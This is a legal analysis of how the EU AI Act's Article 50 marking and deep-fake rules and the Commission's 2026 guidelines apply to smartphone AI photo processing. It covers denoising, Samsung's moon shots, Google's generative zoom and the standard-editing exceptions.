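A maker could also argue that its processing is harmless. The May draft gave this argument some support by listing an insignificantly low risk of deception as one reason an output might not be synthetic content, but the European Commission dropped that passage. The Commission kept an exclusion for content unrelated to the aim of preventing deception, but only if people cannot perceive the content or are not meant to interpret or act on it. Camera images sent straight to a barcode reader would meet this test, but a holiday snapshot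 would not.

The live preview on the phone's screen may not need marking. Providers may be exempt from marking real-time content that people consume immediately and nobody stores, but only if marking is not technically feasible and viewers know that AI generated or manipulated the content. A preview that already shows AI zoom is short-lived enough for this exemption, but the maker would still have to tell the user that AI altered the image.

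### Altered compared with what?

Many of the remaining cases depend on the editing exceptions, which the next section covers. One of these exceptions raises a problem specific to cameras. It makes marking unnecessary if the AI does not substantially alter "the input data provided by the deployer" or its meaning. With an editing program, the input is clear. In the generative-fill edit, it is a finished photograph, and anyone with that file can compare it with the result. The Commission's examples assume this situation, since they refer to "existing images" and to what is visible in "the original file". A camera has no original file in this sense, because the photograph is the first picture the user receives.

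The wording fits cameras badly in another way. The exception mentions only input data provided by the deployer, whereas a camera acquires its data directly from the sensor. Article 3(33) of the Act defines input data more broadly, as data "provided to or directly acquired by an AI system". A private person taking a photograph is also not a deployer under the Act, so the exception, read literally, would never apply to family pictures. Makers would then depend on the exemption for standard editing, which is about preparing existing content, and might have to mark nearly every picture that a network has processed. Such a mark would not distinguish an enhanced picture of the moon from an ordinary street scene. An authority will more likely read "deployer" here as whoever operates the system. The summary table of the four duties in the July guidelines omits the words "provided by the deployer".

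Even on this generous reading, the input could be the raw sensor readings, the merged picture that went into the last AI step, or the scene as the user saw it. The choice greatly changes the answer in the previous section's worked example, where the sensor recorded 100 for two neighbouring points and a generative zoom returned (60, 140). These values average to 100 when merged back into one pixel, so the software altered nothing that the sensor had recorded. Compared with the cautious estimate of (100, 100), each point changed by 40. Compared with the scene, the zoom is exactly right if the points really were (60, 140), and wrong by 80 at each point if they were (140, 60).

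| Test picture | Compared with the sensor readings | Compared with the picture before the last AI step | Compared with the scene as the user saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoised night shot | Values change everywhere, but the street is the same | Small change, unless the network draws new texture | Cleaner and often brighter, but the same street |
| Moon shot | The added craters are finer than the readings can confirm | Large change: a blurred disc gains detail | Little change, if the added detail matches the real moon |
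| Face-swapped group photo | One frame as input: a face has changed. All frames as input: every face was already there | Large change: another face replaces the blinking one | Changed: nobody saw everyone smiling at once |

Raw readings are hard to compare with a finished picture, though using them seems strict because they are the closest thing to what the camera recorded. If every changed value counts, ordinary colour correction alone alters the whole image. If the result only has to fit the readings, a network can freely add invented detail wherever the sensor recorded little. The outcome also depends on how one reads the word "or" in the exception. Meding and Sorge concluded that a picture needs no mark if either its data or its meaning stays largely intact, while the European Commission treats a significant change to either as substantial. A night shot with new values and the same meaning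 is exempt on the first reading. It could need a mark on the second, but the Commission separately lists noise reduction among the exempt edits.

Comparing a picture with the scene as the user saw it comes closest to what people care about. Meding and Sorge used a similar comparison when they asked whether Samsung's moon pictures were deep fakes. They argued that the processed moon is nearer to human perception than an unprocessed one, and that the software only overcomes a technical limitation. But nobody can retrieve the scene later to check the picture against it. The comparison also fails at long zoom, where the phone may sharply display a licence plate that the user may never have been able to read.

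The picture before the last AI step is the most practical baseline. The maker has it at the moment of capture and can run the comparison that Punnappurath and colleagues proposed for finding suspect pixels. But an earlier step in the pipeline may already have invented detail, which the comparison would miss. To catch that detail, an authority would have to ask for the picture before the first generative step, which may never exist in viewable form.

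### Makers, photographers and private users

If the duty applies, the phone maker is normally the provider, even if it did not write the software. The Act's definition includes companies that have an AI system developed for them and sell it under their own name. A phone maker that buys its night mode from a supplier is therefore responsible for marking. It may use the supplier's marking technology, but it must still be able to show that the result complies. The developer of a separate camera app is the provider of any generative zoom it adds itself.

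Updates complicate this because phones often gain camera features after purchase. ACT, an association of app developers, asked the Commission to clarify how the transition period applied to AI features added this way, and to confirm that a routine model update does not count as placing a new system on the market (ACT's *Stakeholder consultation on the draft Guidelines on the transparency requirements* (2026)). The extra time for older systems ended on 2 December 2026, so the question now matters mainly for pictures taken between August and December.

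A professional photographer who uses such a phone is a deployer, who must label deep fakes but does not have to mark pictures. The Commission counts freelance work as professional, along with any activity that regularly brings a person economic benefit. A wedding photographer working alone is therefore a deployer. A newspaper that hires a freelancer remains the deployer if the freelancer works under its control.

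A deployer uses the system under their own authority, and it is debatable how much authority a photographer has in an automatic pipeline. The Commission looks for responsibility over the decision to use the system and over how it is used, and does not require technical control. A photographer may be unable to switch off the neural denoiser and may not know that it exists, but the photographer chose the phone and chose to publish the picture, which is probably enough. To give companies some relief on this point, the DIHK, the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry, wanted authorities that set fines to consider how much influence a company had on the AI system's development and how transparent the system was.

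For private users, only the maker's duty to mark the image remains. The Commission's example of private use is a personal Christmas card with deep fakes on it. If a family puts a face-swapped group photo on such a card, Google has to mark the file unless the swap is exempt, and the family doesn't have to do anything. The printed card won't carry any mark stored in the file's metadata, so only a watermark in the pixels could survive.

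### What the industry told the Commission

The Commission consulted the public twice. The first consultation ran from 4 September to 9 October 2025, according to the law firm Garrigues' summary, *EU public consultation on detecting and labelling AI-generated content concludes*. Question 5 gave makers a clear opportunity to raise their case, because it asked for examples of systems whose status was in doubt and of systems that might fall under the exceptions. The human rights organisation WITNESS, in its response *Art. 50* (2025), listed tools that animate still photographs and so mix real pixels with generated ones, but it did not list cameras. It wanted guidance on disclosing the "recipe" of human and AI elements in such material.

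The second consultation, on the European Commission's *Draft of the guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026), ran from 8 May to 3 June 2026. ACT's response does not mention camera processing. Neither does BSA's *Joint Industry Statement* (2026), which four technology associations sent on 3 July, though it includes a one-line request to clarify when AI-modified content must be marked. The retailers' association EuroCommerce (2026) warned that the draft's combined reading of marking and deep fakes could cover routine commercial practices such as product image enhancement.

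These statements do not show whether any phone or camera maker asked for its own exemption. The July text exempts technical processing and reconstruction within medical devices, although a scanner that fills in missing measurements solves the same inverse problem as a phone taking a photo at night. The list of exempt operations has no corresponding entry for cameras.

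## Standard editing and substantial alteration

Camera software that qualifies as an AI system and manipulates images can still be exempt from the marking duty under the last sentence of Article 50(2). Providers are exempt "to the extent the AI systems perform an assistive function for standard editing", or where the systems "do not substantially alter" the deployer's input data or its semantics, meaning what the content conveys. The AI Omnibus amended only paragraph 7 of the article, as the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 50* shows, so the wording of these exceptions is unchanged.

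The exceptions for standard editing and insubstantial alteration apply only to the duty to mark images. As Meding and Sorge pointed out, the duty to label deep fakes has no similar exception for editing. A newspaper may therefore have to label a picture that the maker of its software did not have to mark.

### The tool's job and the size of the change

The test for standard editing is the tool's job, while an alteration is substantial if the result departs far from the input. A tool that removes dust spots does standard editing, but it changes what the picture shows if it also deletes a distant aircraft that looks like dust. A tool that paints one more leaf on a tree adds content, which is not standard editing, but it hardly alters the picture. The Act joins these exceptions with "or", so a provider needs only one, and both tools look exempt on the wording alone.

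The words "to the extent" tie the exemption to a particular use of a system, whereas Recital 133 excludes systems "performing primarily an assistive function", which suggests that a program is either wholly exempt or not exempt at all. On that reading, an editing program used mainly for retouching would not have to mark any of its output, even from its generative tools, while a chatbot that occasionally sharpens a photograph would have to mark the sharpened picture. A recital helps to interpret an article but cannot override it, and the Commission followed the article. Under paragraph 92 of its July guidelines, a system that can both generate content and make minor alterations does not have to mark the minor alterations. A phone maker therefore cannot exempt its whole camera app, but it does not have to mark every photograph just because the app has one generative feature.

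In paragraph 90, the European Commission defines standard editing as preparing existing content for publication or distribution, which "does not involve generating new content". Its aims include removing obvious technical errors, meeting layout or accessibility requirements and following the practices of a sector. Editing stops being standard when it materially changes the content in a way that affects "meaning, style or intent". Under paragraph 91, an alteration is substantial if the AI system has significantly manipulated the input data or its semantics. This mostly restates "substantial" as "significantly", and the rest depends on a case-by-case assessment of factors such as the format, the type of media and any change that affects meaning, style or intent.

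These definitions bring the two exceptions much closer. The dust remover that deletes an aircraft no longer qualifies as standard editing, because standard editing must now preserve the image's meaning. The European Commission also gives a single list of exempt examples for both exceptions, without saying which exception covers each example. Its public question-and-answer page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, covers standard editing but not substantial alteration. The exceptions still differ in that only the definition of standard editing rules out new content. The maker of the leaf-painting tool can therefore still argue that the change is too small to be substantial.

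Paragraph 90 does not explain what "assistive function" adds or settle whether an edit can become standard simply because everyone uses it. Meding and Sorge considered this question for Google's Best Take. They argued that combining several pictures cannot in itself disqualify an edit, because photographers have long merged exposures and stitched panoramas from shots taken seconds apart. Using AI cannot disqualify it either, or the exception would be pointless. But Google markets Best Take as a special feature, and the software alters selected parts of the picture according to people's facial expressions, which panorama software does not do. They concluded that Best Take can produce deep fakes that the exception does not cover.

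If an edit counts as standard because it is common, the exception will grow as tools spread. Neural denoising is already routine on phones, and edits that are new today may be routine in a few years. The Commission's definition limits this growth by requiring that the editing prepare existing content without changing its meaning, but it also refers to sectoral practices, so custom still matters. The July guidelines list face replacement among the changes that need a mark, which covers the face-swapped group photo that Meding and Sorge were hesitant about.

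### What changed between May and July

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations*, published for consultation in May 2026, defined both exceptions in almost the same words as the final text, but the examples changed a great deal between the two versions.

| Edit to a photograph | Draft of May 2026 | Final text of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise reduction | Exempt | Exempt if meaning and substance stay the same |
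| Sharpening | Exempt if limited | Exempt if it improves clarity |
| Removing dust spots and red-eye | Exempt | Exempt |
| Turning black and white into colour | Mark | Exempt |
| Blurring or pixelating faces | Mark | Exempt |
| Deleting or obscuring a background | Mark | Exempt |
| "Edge image completion"; filling in pixels to change the aspect ratio | Not listed | Exempt |
| Extreme changes of brightness, colour or contrast | Mark | Mark if they change the meaning, intent and message |
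| Adding or removing objects | Mark | Mark if meaning and substance change |
| Replacing a face or modifying it substantially | Not listed | Mark |
| Changing a person's body shape or skin colour | Mark | Mark |
| Composite images | Mark | Mark if they change how people, objects, events or facts appear |

Three edits moved from one list to the other, and several of the remaining duties to mark now depend on whether the edit changes the image's meaning. The draft gave a grey sky turned blue as an example of an extreme colour change. The July text drops that example, so whether a bluer sky needs a mark now depends on the image's message. It probably wouldn't need one in a holiday snapshot, might in a hotel's advertisement, and certainly would in a news picture of a storm.

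Some of the changes from the draft correct obvious mistakes. The draft would have required a newspaper's software to mark a picture as manipulated because AI had blurred a bystander's face, although nobody mistakes a blurred face for a real one. Exempting background deletion is harder to defend. If a politician speaks to an almost empty hall and an editor replaces the hall with plain grey, the edit fits the exemption even though it removes the evidence of how few people came. To require a mark, an authority would have to rely on the definitions and ignore the example.

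The wording is also inconsistent in a way that affects cameras. Noise reduction is exempt if it does not change "the meaning or the substance" of the content, but removing an object requires a mark if it changes "meaning and substance". Taken literally, if an edit changed the substance but not the meaning, noise reduction would lose its exemption, while object removal would stay off the list of edits that need a mark. The Commission is very unlikely to have intended to treat noise reduction more strictly.

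In a letter of 18 June, *Concerns disproportionate broad scope AI Act Guidelines on transparency* (2026), the retailers' association EuroCommerce called the concepts of standard editing and substantial alteration "insufficiently clear and difficult to operationalise" and asked for clear thresholds and examples from its sector. The Commission later supplied more examples but no thresholds.

### Generated pixels and new content

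Several of the exempt edits generate pixels, which fits badly with a definition that rules out new content. A dust remover covers each spot with values estimated from its surroundings. Colourising software has to produce three colour values for each pixel from a single brightness value, and because many colours share the same shade of grey, it may turn a green uniform brown. The Commission does not explain "edge image completion", but it presumably means filling the blank wedges left at the borders when software levels a tilted picture.

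Filling in pixels to change the aspect ratio can produce much more than that, and the guidelines set no upper limit. If an editor widens a 4:3 photograph to 16:9 by adding strips at the sides, the strips make up a quarter of the result. If the editor turns a 16:9 photograph into an upright 9:16 one without cropping, about 68% of the new picture is generated.

The list also includes an example from text, AI translation, which is exempt if it keeps the meaning, even though every word is new. The law firm Covington (2026) had counted translations among the changes that needed a mark under the May draft, but Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* lists them among the exemptions in the final text.

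The definition and the examples are consistent if "new content" means new subject matter. Extending a beach photo with more sand would then add pixels but not new content, while an extension that included a second boat would add both. The entry on pixel filling supports this reading because it ends with "other non-substantive edits", which implies that the filling itself must be non-substantive. On this reading, generated pixels matter only when what they show affects the image's meaning. Sekwenz (2026) reached a similar view from a study of platform rules in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*. Her test is whether AI materially changes the communicative status of the content, which noise reduction and colour correction may well not do.

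Another principle, that editing may repair faults in the recording, would explain part of the list. Dust on the sensor and the red glow that a flash produces in people's eyes were never in the scene, so removing them repairs the recording. Removing a person from a beach falsifies the scene, even though the software may fill the gap in the same way as it does for dust. Correcting noise or a tilted horizon also fits this principle. Colourising and widening do not, since they add things that the camera never recorded, so the Commission has exempted more than repairs.

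Meaning alone does not explain which edits are exempt. Both definitions mention style, so software that turns a photograph into a watercolour may go beyond standard editing without changing what the picture shows. Yet colourising an old photograph is exempt, although it changes the style at least as much as many filters do.

The larger difficulty is that Article 50(2) binds providers, who do not know what a picture will be used for. When someone makes the sky bluer, the developer of the editing tool cannot tell whether the picture is a holiday snapshot or a hotel advertisement. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of how social media platforms label AI content, turned the Commission's examples into rules for classifying posts but still cautions that every case needs its own assessment, even though the researchers could see each finished post in context. A provider has to build the decision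 into its software beforehand, so in practice it will classify editing features rather than individual pictures.

If a cautious provider marks the output of every doubtful feature, platforms can use the marks to find AI content, and not all of them respond with a label. Sekwenz examined the EU's public database of moderation decisions, which platforms must report under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online services. Of about 153 million decisions filed under "synthetic media" up to April 2026, about 130 million removed content, 19 million demoted it and 1.4 million labelled it. The figures do not show that platforms acted because the content was synthetic, but they are a reason not to assume that needless marks are harmless.

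### The pistol and the brightness change

Meding and Sorge object to the words "input data" in the substantial-alteration exception. They edited the same photograph in two ways, adding a stylised pistol in one version and slightly changing the brightness around a hand in the other. Both versions had a root-mean-square difference from the original of 1.83. This measure is the square root of the average squared difference across all colour values.

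The scores can match because the measure averages a local change over the whole picture. On a scale of 0 to 255, changing one pixel in a thousand by 58 levels gives a root-mean-square difference of about 1.83, and so does changing one pixel in ten by 5.8 levels. If a night picture has noise of about 10 levels and the software removes all of it, the difference is about 10, more than five times the score for adding a weapon.

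They read "or" to mean that largely intact data are enough for an exemption, however much the meaning changes, so the provider would not have to mark the pistol picture. They call this an unnecessary backdoor. Reading "input data" to include what the picture shows would avoid this result, but they see little room for that because the Act lists the semantics separately. They propose deleting the reference to input data and keeping only the test of meaning.

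There is a good case for keeping it. In ordinary English, a rule that exempts guests who "do not damage the furniture or the walls" covers only those who damage neither. Read this way, the exception requires that neither the data nor the semantics change substantially, which closes the backdoor. The reference to data then also covers cases that a test of meaning alone would miss. For example, a generative model could redraw an entire photograph, keeping the same people, place and message but inventing every texture. If only meaning counted, the model's maker would not have to mark the result, although almost none of its pixels came from the camera.

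A developer can also measure changes to data automatically, but not changes to meaning. The pistol example shows that an average over the whole picture is a poor measure, though the largest change in any small area would easily distinguish the two versions. Masks like those of Punnappurath and colleagues work in a similar way. However, no measure of this kind shows how harmful a change is. Removing red-eye changes a few pixels a lot and deceives nobody, while turning a blurred 3 into an 8 may take only a slight change.

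Paragraph 91 of the Commission's text covers a significant change to either "the input data or its semantics". The pistol therefore needs a mark, as does any other inserted object that changes the meaning and substance of a picture. Read literally, the same sentence would also cover denoising and colourising, which change nearly all the data, but the Commission names both as exempt. Its other list is headed as examples of "semantic changes", and none of the edits there needs a mark solely because it changes the data.

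In practice, the guidelines give the input data almost no independent role, which is close to what Meding and Sorge wanted. But they don't amend the Act or bind courts, so a company accused over an edit like the pistol could still argue for the reading that exempts it. The redrawn photograph remains unsettled, since no example covers a picture that keeps its meaning but loses nearly all its recorded detail.

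### When denoising needs a mark

Neural denoising by itself is exempt. Random noise is an obvious technical error, removing it is a long-established part of preparing a photograph, and the Commission names noise removal among the exempt edits. Under the Commission's approach, it doesn't matter that denoising changes the image data substantially. The phone maker therefore doesn't have to mark the usual denoised night shot, which is a cleaner picture of the same street.

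The case is less clear when the network has been trained for realism and draws crisp bricks on a wall that the sensor recorded as a dim, noisy patch. If new content means new subject matter, the bricks are not new content, because the picture already showed a wall. The meaning of the street scene does not change either, so the picture is probably exempt. The exemption is most doubtful under the condition about substance that the Commission added in July, because if the wall was plaster, the picture now shows the wrong material. That error would not matter in a holiday picture, but it might matter to a surveyor assessing the building.

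A denoiser can also remove things, as when a network that averages over many possible scenes smooths away a faint figure in a doorway. The May draft required a mark for deleting information visible in the original file. Under the July text, removing a person needs a mark only if it changes the meaning and substance of the picture. Removing a passer-by in the dark may not meet that test, but removing a figure near the scene of a burglary does.

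Letters and digits are the hardest case, and the answer depends on what the camera recorded. If the noisy picture still shows a 3 on a licence plate and the denoised one shows an 8, the software has changed the number. The result fails the condition for noise reduction and counts as a substantial alteration, so it needs a mark even if the tool is routine.

If the digit was illegible in the noisy picture and the network drew a sharp 8, the maker can argue that the original had no meaning to change. This argument would have failed under the May draft, which listed adding "information not present in the original" among the changes that need a mark. A readable plate number is information. The July list mentions only objects and persons. It also exempts pixel filling "for enhanced clarity", which a maker could read as covering this case.

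Even so, the better view is that the sharp 8 needs a mark. Replacing a blurred digit with a sharp one changes the image's meaning, because viewers will think the camera captured a legible digit. This misleads people in the way that Article 50 aims to prevent. That is so even if the 8 is correct, since neither the maker nor the viewer can check. The Commission wants another exception in Article 50, for chatbots that are obviously AI, to be read narrowly because the exception deprives people of transparency. An authority could reason the same way here.

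The maker's other defence is that a denoiser performs the same assistive function even if it occasionally gets a digit wrong. This fits the text of the Act quite well, since the standard-editing exception concerns what the system does, but it fits poorly with paragraph 90 of the guidelines, which makes the outcome decisive. A court that preferred the Act's wording could accept the defence.

Removing the grain from a well-lit face leaves the person recognisable and is plainly exempt. If the face covers only a few pixels, however, a network trained for realism may give it different eyes or another expression. The July list requires a mark for substantial facial modification, whether or not it changes the image's meaning. The same applies to changing a person's skin colour, so a night mode that noticeably lightens someone's skin would be covered, even if the developers only meant to correct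 the colours.

The maker's duty is therefore clear for some individual pictures but very hard to carry out. Suppose that phones in the EU take a billion night pictures a year and that denoising alters a character or a face in one out of every 100,000. Then 10,000 pictures a year need a mark, and nothing in the files distinguishes them from the rest. The maker cannot rely on the Act's technical feasibility limit, because it concerns the quality of the marks, and marking every night picture is feasible. But people would learn almost nothing about any particular picture from such a mark.

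A more selective approach would build on the before-and-after comparison that Punnappurath and colleagues proposed, and add a mark only where the network has drawn definite structure in an area containing text or a face. Alternatively, developers could limit the detail the network adds in those areas, so that an illegible plate stays illegible. This removes most of the legal risk without any mark, but makes the photograph duller.

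## Moon photographs and AI zoom on smartphones

In photographs of the moon, Samsung phones add craters that the camera did not record. Astronomers mapped these craters long ago, so anyone can check that they are correct. By contrast, when a night mode draws a sharp digit on an illegible licence plate, nobody can tell from the picture whether the digit is right.

### The blurred-moon experiment

Samsung introduced a 100x zoom, called Space Zoom, with the Galaxy S20 Ultra in 2020. Its moon pictures looked so good that people soon accused the company of faking them. According to Laptop Mag's *Are the Samsung Galaxy S23 Ultra's incredible Moon shots fake?*, the magazine *Input* investigated in 2021 and concluded that Samsung was not faking the pictures.

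The suspicion had a basis in optics. Light spreads out when it passes through a small opening, so a small lens cannot separate points that lie close together. A phone's longest lens has an opening of about 5 mm, so it can separate only about 70 points across the moon's disc, each about 50 km wide. It can record the dark plains and the largest craters, but little else.

MacRumors' *Samsung 'Fake' Moon Shots Controversy Puts Computational Photography in the Spotlight* describes a test that the Reddit user ibreakphotos published on 10 March 2023. The user downloaded a sharp picture of the moon, shrank it to 170 by 170 pixels, clipped the highlights (which turns the brightest areas uniform white) and blurred the result. At that size, each pixel covers at least 20 km of the moon's surface, even before the blurring. The user displayed the picture on a monitor, turned off the lights and photographed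 the screen from across the room with a Samsung phone. The phone's picture showed craters that were not on the screen.

The test was strong because the experimenter knew exactly what was in front of the lens, which almost nobody does with an ordinary photograph. It also ruled out the most innocent explanation, that the phone had combined many frames into a sharper one. Every frame showed the same blurred picture, so merging them could reduce noise but not blur.

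One reader who commented on Hackaday's *AI and Savvy Marketing Create Dubious Moon Photos* (2023) objected that blurring does not remove information and that software can sometimes reverse it. This is partly true, but shrinking and clipping a picture do destroy information. The user's follow-up tests address the objection more directly. In one, the user pasted a plain grey square onto the blurred moon, and Android Authority (2023) reports that the phone added lunar detail to the square, which had no detail to recover. By one commenter's account, a grey patch on the surrounding sky stayed plain. In another test, described in HotHardware's *Are Samsung's Space Zoom Moon Shots Fake?*, the screen showed two blurred moons, one full and one cut in half, and only the full one gained detail. The software therefore seems to detect a moon first and add texture only where it finds one.

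Other people had mixed results when they repeated the experiment. PhoneArena's *Concluded* followed the method with a Galaxy S23 Ultra at 20x zoom and got a picture that looked even less like the moon than the blurred original. When the writer moved further back and zoomed to about 50x, the craters appeared. This fits PetaPixel's *Samsung Accused of Faking Zoomed Photos of the Moon with AI*, which reports that the phones detect the moon best from about 25x. A Laptop Mag writer and more than half a dozen colleagues never got close to the Reddit result. The writer suggested that the software version, the room's lighting, the amount of blur or the monitor might explain the difference.

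The failures show that the effect depends on conditions, but they do not refute the successes, because a phone that only cleaned up what it recorded would never produce craters from the blurred picture.

### Samsung's account

Samsung responded within days. In a statement that PetaPixel published on 14 March, the company said that AI recognises the moon and enhances its detail, but denied "any image overlaying". Samsung gives a fuller account on a support page last updated in April 2024. The moon feature has been part of Scene Optimizer since the Galaxy S21 series and works in several steps:

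1. A neural network trained on moon shapes from full to crescent looks for the moon and finds the area it occupies. It does not recognise a moon behind clouds.
2. The phone adjusts the brightness so that the moon shows clearly, which also darkens the sky around it. A function called Zoom Lock steadies the view.
3. When the user presses the shutter, Scene Optimizer decides whether to apply the "detail enhancement engine".
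4. The camera merges more than ten frames to reduce noise.
5. The detail enhancement engine, also based on deep learning, removes the remaining noise and enhances the detail.

The Reddit experiment isolates the last step, because merging could not add any detail. According to The Verge, Samsung's flow chart describes the engine as a convolutional neural network, a type commonly used for images, and includes a comparison with a high-resolution reference. This comparison is most likely the training stage, in which the network learns to turn poor moon pictures into good ones.

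Samsung's denial of overlaying can therefore be accurate without settling the question. The phone doesn't need to store a picture of the moon, because its network learned in training what the lunar surface looks like. MacRumors says Huawei's phones, by contrast, simply place a stored picture over the user's. A phone that found the moon with hand-written rules and pasted in a stored picture would contain no AI system for this task, so Article 50 would not apply, although even less of the result would come from the exposure.

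Users can disable the enhancement by turning off Scene Optimizer in the camera settings. Trusted Reviews' *Those lovely Samsung phone moon photos derided as ‘AI fakes’* reports that the moon then comes out blurry. Xiaomi and Vivo phones instead put moon enhancement in a separate "Supermoon" mode that users have to select, so they at least know that the phone is doing something special. With either design, people who see only the finished picture get no notice of the enhancement.

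### From the moon to everything else

Samsung still advertises its zoom for photographing the moon. Its 2026 flagship, the Galaxy S26 Ultra, offers 100x zoom with what Samsung's *Best AI Camera Phone in India* calls AI-driven processing, and a Samsung-sponsored article in Digital Camera World lists the moon as a subject for the zoom. Samsung has promised to make Scene Optimizer less likely to confuse a real moon with a picture of one, but it is unclear how much of the 2023 system remains.

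In August 2025, a test version of Samsung's One UI 8 software turned the moon purple in photographs taken with some Galaxy S25 Ultra phones. PhoneArena's *Your Galaxy S25 Ultra might turn the Moon purple* reported that the preview looked normal, that the colour changed only after capture, and that turning off Scene Optimizer did not seem to help. Android Authority's *Goodbye purple moons* (2025) reports that Samsung fixed the fault in the next test version. The fault affected colour, not craters, but it suggests that the phone still processes pictures when Scene Optimizer is off.

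Google went further in 2025 with a generative zoom that is not limited to one subject. The Pixel 10 Pro's Pro Res Zoom reaches 100x and uses a diffusion model, a type of generative model that learns to turn noise into images. It was the first diffusion model in the Pixel camera, according to Google's *10 things to know about the camera on Pixel 10*. Diffusion models usually work in many small steps, but Google's *See Pixel 10 Pro's new zoom tech in action* explains that this one needs a single step and runs on the phone within seconds.

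*The Pixel 11 series* (Boone and Rathi, 2026) announced Google's next generation of Pixel phones on 12 August 2026, with Pro models that zoom to 120x. Google's *How Pixel’s AI Zoom Delivers Clear Photos From Far Away* describes two stages. Up to 30x, the phone merges a burst of frames and uses natural hand movement to gather real detail. Beyond 30x, it still captures several frames, but generative AI rebuilds the distant image with "new, detail-rich pixels".

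Isaac Reynolds, who manages the Pixel camera product at Google, told The Verge that "Generative AI is just a different algorithm with different artifacts". Every method of enlarging a picture makes errors, but those of older methods mostly look like blur or smearing, which viewers can recognize as flaws, while a diffusion model's errors can look like real objects. In a 2026 comparison at 100x zoom, Tom's Guide's *I put the Galaxy S26 Ultra vs. Pixel 10 Pro XL* found that the Pixel's sparrow looked like an actual photo and the Samsung's looked painted. The tester also thought some of the Pixel's results looked completely made up.

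According to Android Authority, Google says its zoom does not use the diffusion model on people in a picture, who get more traditional processing. Android Authority also reports that, at a briefing before the launch, Google said this was to prevent "inaccurate representation". The restriction seems to have still applied in 2026, since PetaPixel's *Google Pixel 11 Pro Review* (2026) found that the zoom works on animals and objects but does not modify people with AI.

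The same reasoning applies to text, because a changed letter misrepresents a sign as much as a changed nose misrepresents a person. Google's advice, however, concerns wildlife, landscapes and landmarks, for which it recommends the zoom. It suggests staying between 30x and 60x for animals, probably because fur is hard to imitate. PhoneArena describes a user's 100x picture containing text unrelated to the original. The zoom can also distort objects, as in an early 100x sample described by Android Authority, where a passenger jet has very thin wings and an engine that is not attached to the wing.

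Google discloses all this on its blog and shop pages. That helps people choosing a phone, but not those who later receive a picture of the jet. They depend on a mark in the file, which Article 50(2) is meant to provide.

### The case for an ordinary photograph

Meding and Sorge argue that a processed phone picture of the real moon can count as authentic because nobody expects the moon's appearance to change. The moon turns once on its axis in each orbit of the Earth, so apart from a slight wobble it always shows us the same side. They say the AI only helps the phone overcome a technical limit, so the picture is not a deep fake in itself.

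This defence is stronger than it may first appear, because the detail Samsung's network adds is right. At long zoom a network usually has to guess between several possible scenes, as with a blurred licence plate. Once the software has recognised the moon, however, it only has to find the phase, the lighting and the tilt of the disc, and the exposure can supply those. Pixel Envy's blog post *Moon Zoom Questions* makes a similar point, calling the moon such a predictable object that software can reliably infer missing details.

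The defence doesn't extend to Google's zoom, which uses a diffusion model to sharpen any distant subject. The model can add feathers typical of sparrows, but they may not match those of the sparrow in the photo.

### Three objections

A photograph normally shows what was there because it would have looked different if the scene had been different. This isn't true of the added craters. If a meteorite had made a new crater the night before, the network would still have drawn the old surface. The grey square comes close to testing this, since the user altered the image of the moon and the phone drew lunar texture over the alteration. As PhoneArena's writer complained, anyone with a Galaxy Ultra can take much the same picture. The picture is evidence that the moon was in the sky, and of its phase, but its fine detail is not evidence of how the moon looked that evening.

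A network trained on ordinary moons might remove or distort anything unusual in a photograph, such as a spacecraft crossing the moon's disc. This matters if someone offers the picture as proof of the event. It matters less for a holiday album, where a defender of AI zoom can fairly answer that nobody uses a phone to look for new craters.

Another objection is that the software can mistake something else for the moon. The detail the network adds is correct only if the object really is the moon, and the Reddit user showed that a picture on a screen can pass for it. Reported tests do not support critics' worry that lamps and other round, bright objects can too. Hackaday reports that a ping-pong ball did not trigger the effect, and neither did half a moon when a full one was beside it. A pale globe lamp against a black sky could conceivably fool some version of the software, but only a picture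 on a screen has been shown to do so. Meding and Sorge accept that the result of such a mistake is a deep fake.

Enhanced moon photographs can also mislead viewers about other objects in the frame, even though the enhancement did not alter them. A viewer who sees sharp craters may assume that the phone recorded everything else just as well. If a distant tower beside the moon looks smooth, the viewer may conclude that it has no windows, when in fact the lens could not resolve them.

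Samsung explains that its processing also makes the sky around the moon darker than it really was in photographs taken in the early evening. These photographs show the craters correctly, but the time of day may look wrong.

### Truthful, but perhaps not authentic

The AI Act defines a deep fake partly as content that would "falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". In its July guidelines, the European Commission defines authenticity as whether content is what it purports to be in its source or creation process, and truthfulness as whether what it represents is factually correct.

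By these definitions, the ordinary moon shot is truthful, because the craters are where they should be. Its authenticity is doubtful, because most people assume a zoomed photograph shows what the lens captured, and here the fine surface detail came from a neural network's training. The Reddit user reached a similar conclusion. IFLScience's *Redditor Accuses Samsung Of Faking Its Space Zoom Moon Shots* quotes the post as calling the images "not necessarily outright fabrications" but not entirely genuine either.

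Meding and Sorge, who wrote before the guidelines existed, called the picture authentic because the moon always looks the same. In the Commission's vocabulary, that is mainly an argument for truthfulness. It also gives some support for authenticity, since the Commission's examples of what makes content authentic include the actual appearance of objects, and the moon does look like that. Whether the picture is authentic depends on what it is presented as showing, which could be the moon on a certain evening in a family album, or how much detail the camera can capture in a phone review.

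### Does the maker have to mark it?

The moon shot meets the basic conditions of Article 50(2) because neural networks find the moon and alter the picture. Whether Samsung has to mark it depends on the exceptions for standard editing and insubstantial alteration.

The case for an exemption is good. Samsung describes its processing in much the same terms as the noise reduction and sharpening on the Commission's exempt list, and the processed picture still shows the moon. Unlike a sharp digit on a blurred number plate, a crater is a detail people are unlikely to act on, and the phone maker can check that it is correct.

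Standard editing must not generate new content, and the Commission also treats a significant change to the input data as substantial. A blurred disc that gains fine detail across its whole surface has changed significantly. However, the Commission gives little weight to changes in the data alone in its examples, so the ordinary moon photo is probably exempt under the guidelines. A court could decide otherwise, since the Act mentions the input data separately and none of the Commission's examples covers detail that a network adds because it has recognised an object.

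The exemption does not apply when the phone wrongly recognizes something as the moon. If it turns a blurred picture on a screen into an apparently real moon, it changes the substance of the photograph, and the file needs a mark. Samsung cannot identify these cases at capture, because software able to detect the error would not have made it. But the software already determines, for every picture, whether to run the detail enhancement engine. Samsung could mark only the pictures on which the engine runs, which is much more informative than marking every picture from a night mode. However, some platforms might then restrict harmless moon pictures as AI content.

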